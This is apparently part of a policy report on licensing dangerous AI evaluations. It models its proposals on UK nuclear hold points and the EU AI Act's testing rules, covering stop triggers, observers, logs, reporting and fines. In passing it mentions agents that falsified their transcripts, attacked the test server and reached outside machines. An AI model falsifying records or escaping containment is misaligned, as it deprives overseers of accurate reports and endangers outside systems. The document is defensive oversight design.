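Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has long experience with hold points. It grants one licence for the whole life of a site and attaches 36 standard conditions, covering everything from design to decommissioning. Many require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for a subject, without prescribing the engineering. ONR then inspects the arrangements and checks whether the operator follows them. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* confirms that the operator keeps primary responsibility for safety.

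The conditions give ONR six legal powers, called specification, approval, consent, direction, agreement and notification. Once ONR approves a document, the operator can't change it without ONR's permission. A consent allows an activity to begin, and a direction orders the operator to do something or to stop.

Condition 22 in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* covers experiments on existing plant, which makes it an especially close parallel to AI testing. The operator divides an experiment into stages where appropriate, and ONR can specify that no stage may start without its consent. ONR can also order the operator to halt and not resume without consent. Only written consent releases these hold points, so the work cannot proceed if ONR does not respond. ONR may also withdraw its consent.

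The nuclear rules are also a good model for stop triggers. ONR's *LC 23*, a guide to operating rules, distinguishes safety limits from the set points at which protective measures act. The plant reaches the set point before the limit, which leaves time to bring it to a safe state. In the invented case, the limit would be an agent reaching an outside machine. Earlier signs, such as an agent attacking the server that runs the test or a monitor that stops reporting, should stop all runs.

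OpenAI's on-call staff had an early sign of this kind in June and let the agents continue. The stop should therefore be automatic, and resuming should require the institute's consent. The stop should freeze the machines without wiping them, since their memory may show what the agent was doing. A reviewer can find a breach by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the last action by any agent.

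### Observers, records and reports

An outside observer would make the institute less dependent on the developer's reports than the FAA was on Boeing's. The observer has to work for the institute and be able to stop the runs and to report without the developer's permission. A developer could hardly breach this condition in secret, because the observer would notice being locked out. The observer could still miss a great deal, since nobody can follow 143 runs a day by eye.

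The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also brings in outsiders, but for a different purpose. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

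The evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. In return, the developer gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The security protocols mainly protect the developer's model and secrets. An authorising body would have to add terms that protect people outside the test and let the evaluator stop it.

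The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) complicates record-keeping because it bars a developer from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. This keeps the developer from studying the test, but an authorising body needs those records if something goes wrong. When an outside evaluator runs the test, the observer, rather than the developer, can keep the disk of records.

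Because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, the machines should keep their own log of commands so that a reviewer can compare it with the transcripts. If the system numbers the log entries consecutively, the reviewer can also see whether any are missing. Nuclear operators normally keep safety records for 30 years, but dangerous records from an AI test should be kept for a much shorter time, because the transcripts themselves may help a criminal.

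The time allowed for reporting an incident should run from the alert. If it runs from when the developer confirms harm, a slow investigation delays the report. The EU code allows up to five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, which could be more than a third of a two-week test. The draft requires a phone call within one hour, even if the caller doesn't know what happened.

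Requiring a signed statement every evening makes it harder to hide an incident. An employee could no longer do so just by staying silent, because someone would have to sign a false document, which many people will refuse to do and which is harder to explain later. The institute can compare the statements with the logs. The developer should also have to tell anyone its agents have affected within a day of identifying them, since those people may not have noticed.

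### Deletion, expiry, liability and penalties

The institute may still need the outputs as evidence, so it should decide when the developer deletes them. If the agents found a real flaw in a standard component of the test targets, the developer should tell the software's owner before deleting the outputs. Marked files would reveal if the developer had failed to delete the outputs from known places.

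The approval has to end when the model or its tools change, which the daily hash would reveal. An expiry date alone would not have helped AISI, which applied a judgement about earlier models to a newer one. The approval should also end if the application turns out to be wrong. Similarly, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for advanced AI, will be able to close an investigation under the same European Union regulation in return for a company's commitments, and reopen it if the company gave incomplete or misleading information.

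The liability clause is for outsiders whose servers an agent damages. Outsiders normally can't enforce a contract between two other parties, but since 1999 English law has let a contract give them that right if it identifies them by name or description. The clause should therefore cover "anyone whose system an agent enters" and state that they may claim directly. A victim who never learns of the intrusion can't claim, so this clause depends on the duty to notify.

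An English court will generally enforce an agreed sum for breach unless the sum is out of all proportion to the institute's legitimate interest in the developer keeping the condition. The draft sets a higher sum for concealment, so that a developer with a problem still has a reason to report it. The law is tougher on nuclear operators, who commit a criminal offence if they break a site licence condition, according to the legal reference service Lexis+.

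### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a permit for testing some AI systems on the public. Article 60 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* gives the article's purpose as speeding up the development and sale of high-risk systems. The article was not written for dangerous-capability tests.

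Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces the article as first enacted. Among other things, the developer must:

- submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, and register the test
- have a base or a legal representative in the EU
- normally get informed consent from the people on whom it tries the system, who may withdraw at any time
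- put suitably qualified people in charge of oversight
- make sure that staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions
- finish within six months, or within twelve if it first notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer
- report serious incidents, and fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

The authority can inspect without notice, and the developer is liable for damage under ordinary law. *Article 76, EU AI Act* also lets the authority suspend or end the test or require changes, but it must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. An AI institute could sensibly copy most of these rules.

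An authorisation scheme for dangerous evaluations should not copy the rule that a test counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Where national law does not recognise approval by silence, the developer has to keep waiting. The rule protects companies from slow officials, which is reasonable when they are testing recruitment software on people who have consented, but it could also let a hazardous test go ahead when nobody at the authority had read the application.

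The amendments to the EU AI Act added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in some physically dangerous products, such as cars, aircraft and machinery. The tester and the authority must agree a plan, and the rule that treats an authority's silence as approval does not apply to these tests.

Article 60, as amended, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so a developer can use the testing route before those duties apply.

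It would not cover the invented hacking test, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a misuse test looks for what the system should never do. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not real-world tests. If a hacking agent escaped, it would affect people who had not consented, and nobody could reliably reverse what it had done.

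### The proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab that could temporarily relax some rules so that companies could try AI products on real customers. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* (2026) describes a licence for each participant that would set out permitted activities, risk thresholds, reporting, monitoring and audits. The Lab could suspend or end a trial immediately if risks emerged or the company broke a condition. It could not relax certain rules, including those on consumer protection, health and safety, and fundamental rights.

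A licence like this contains much of what a dangerous test needs, but the proposal was aimed at sectors such as healthcare, transport and planning. RPC's summary doesn't mention computer-misuse or illegal-image offences. In the consultation, the academic association BILETA (2026) asked for safe harbours for researchers who red-team high-risk models, which would make the Lab more relevant to dangerous evaluations.

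The government had not decided whether to run the Lab centrally or leave it to each sector's regulator. For dangerous tests, a central body would probably work better, because few regulators could afford their own staff who understand containment.

The Lab also needs primary legislation, as Lord Holmes told peers in March (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th March 2026*, 2026). The King's Speech in May included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which Pinsent Masons expected "over the coming months" (*King's Speech*). A written answer published by UK Parliament promised further details shortly. Developers can't get a licence from the Lab until Parliament passes a bill.

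### Where conditions fail

Many conditions depend on the developer reporting its own failures. The fake passwords and the daily copies of the logs help because they let the institute learn of a failure without anyone at the developer deciding to report it. If every prompt report ends the approval, staff will learn to describe incidents as minor. But if a report has no consequences, the developer has less reason to prevent the next incident. A fair compromise would be to let the test resume once the institute has checked the repair, and to end the approval if the developer hid the problem.

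Fines can also be too small. Suppose a developer gains £5 million by skipping a hold point and releasing its model earlier, with a 20% chance of being caught. The fine must exceed £25 million (5 ÷ 0.2) before skipping loses money on average. If the chance rises to 80%, the fine need only exceed £6.25 million. An institute that can't impose large fines should therefore focus on detecting skipped hold points.

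The AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection or withholds an answer the Office has ordered. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion would pay up to about €1.4 million a day. This power covers certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it does not create a permit for dangerous tests. Inspectors may enter premises only in the EU, so they could not inspect servers in Virginia on site.

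A power to suspend does little about a first incident, because suspension usually comes after the harm. AISI's agents had been active for about three days before anyone stopped them. Suspension limits a second incident, but the institute has to rely on the disconnection and on triggers that act automatically within seconds to limit the first.

Finally, conditions can be so strict that nobody applies. The draft has this problem. If agents run day and night for two weeks, the observer condition needs 42 eight-hour shifts, and the hold points add perhaps another two weeks. Nuclear operators have argued about regulatory burdens for years, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* discusses proportionality in the current reforms. But a nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, while the invented developer can withdraw its application and run the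 test unobserved.

The institute can make applying easier by removing any condition whose breach nobody could discover, since it would burden mainly honest developers. It can also license the site and consent to experiments separately, as ONR does. The institute would inspect the developer's server room thoroughly once and approve it for a year, subject to surprise visits. Each new test in that room would then need only a target list, a new trial of the monitor and its own hold points.
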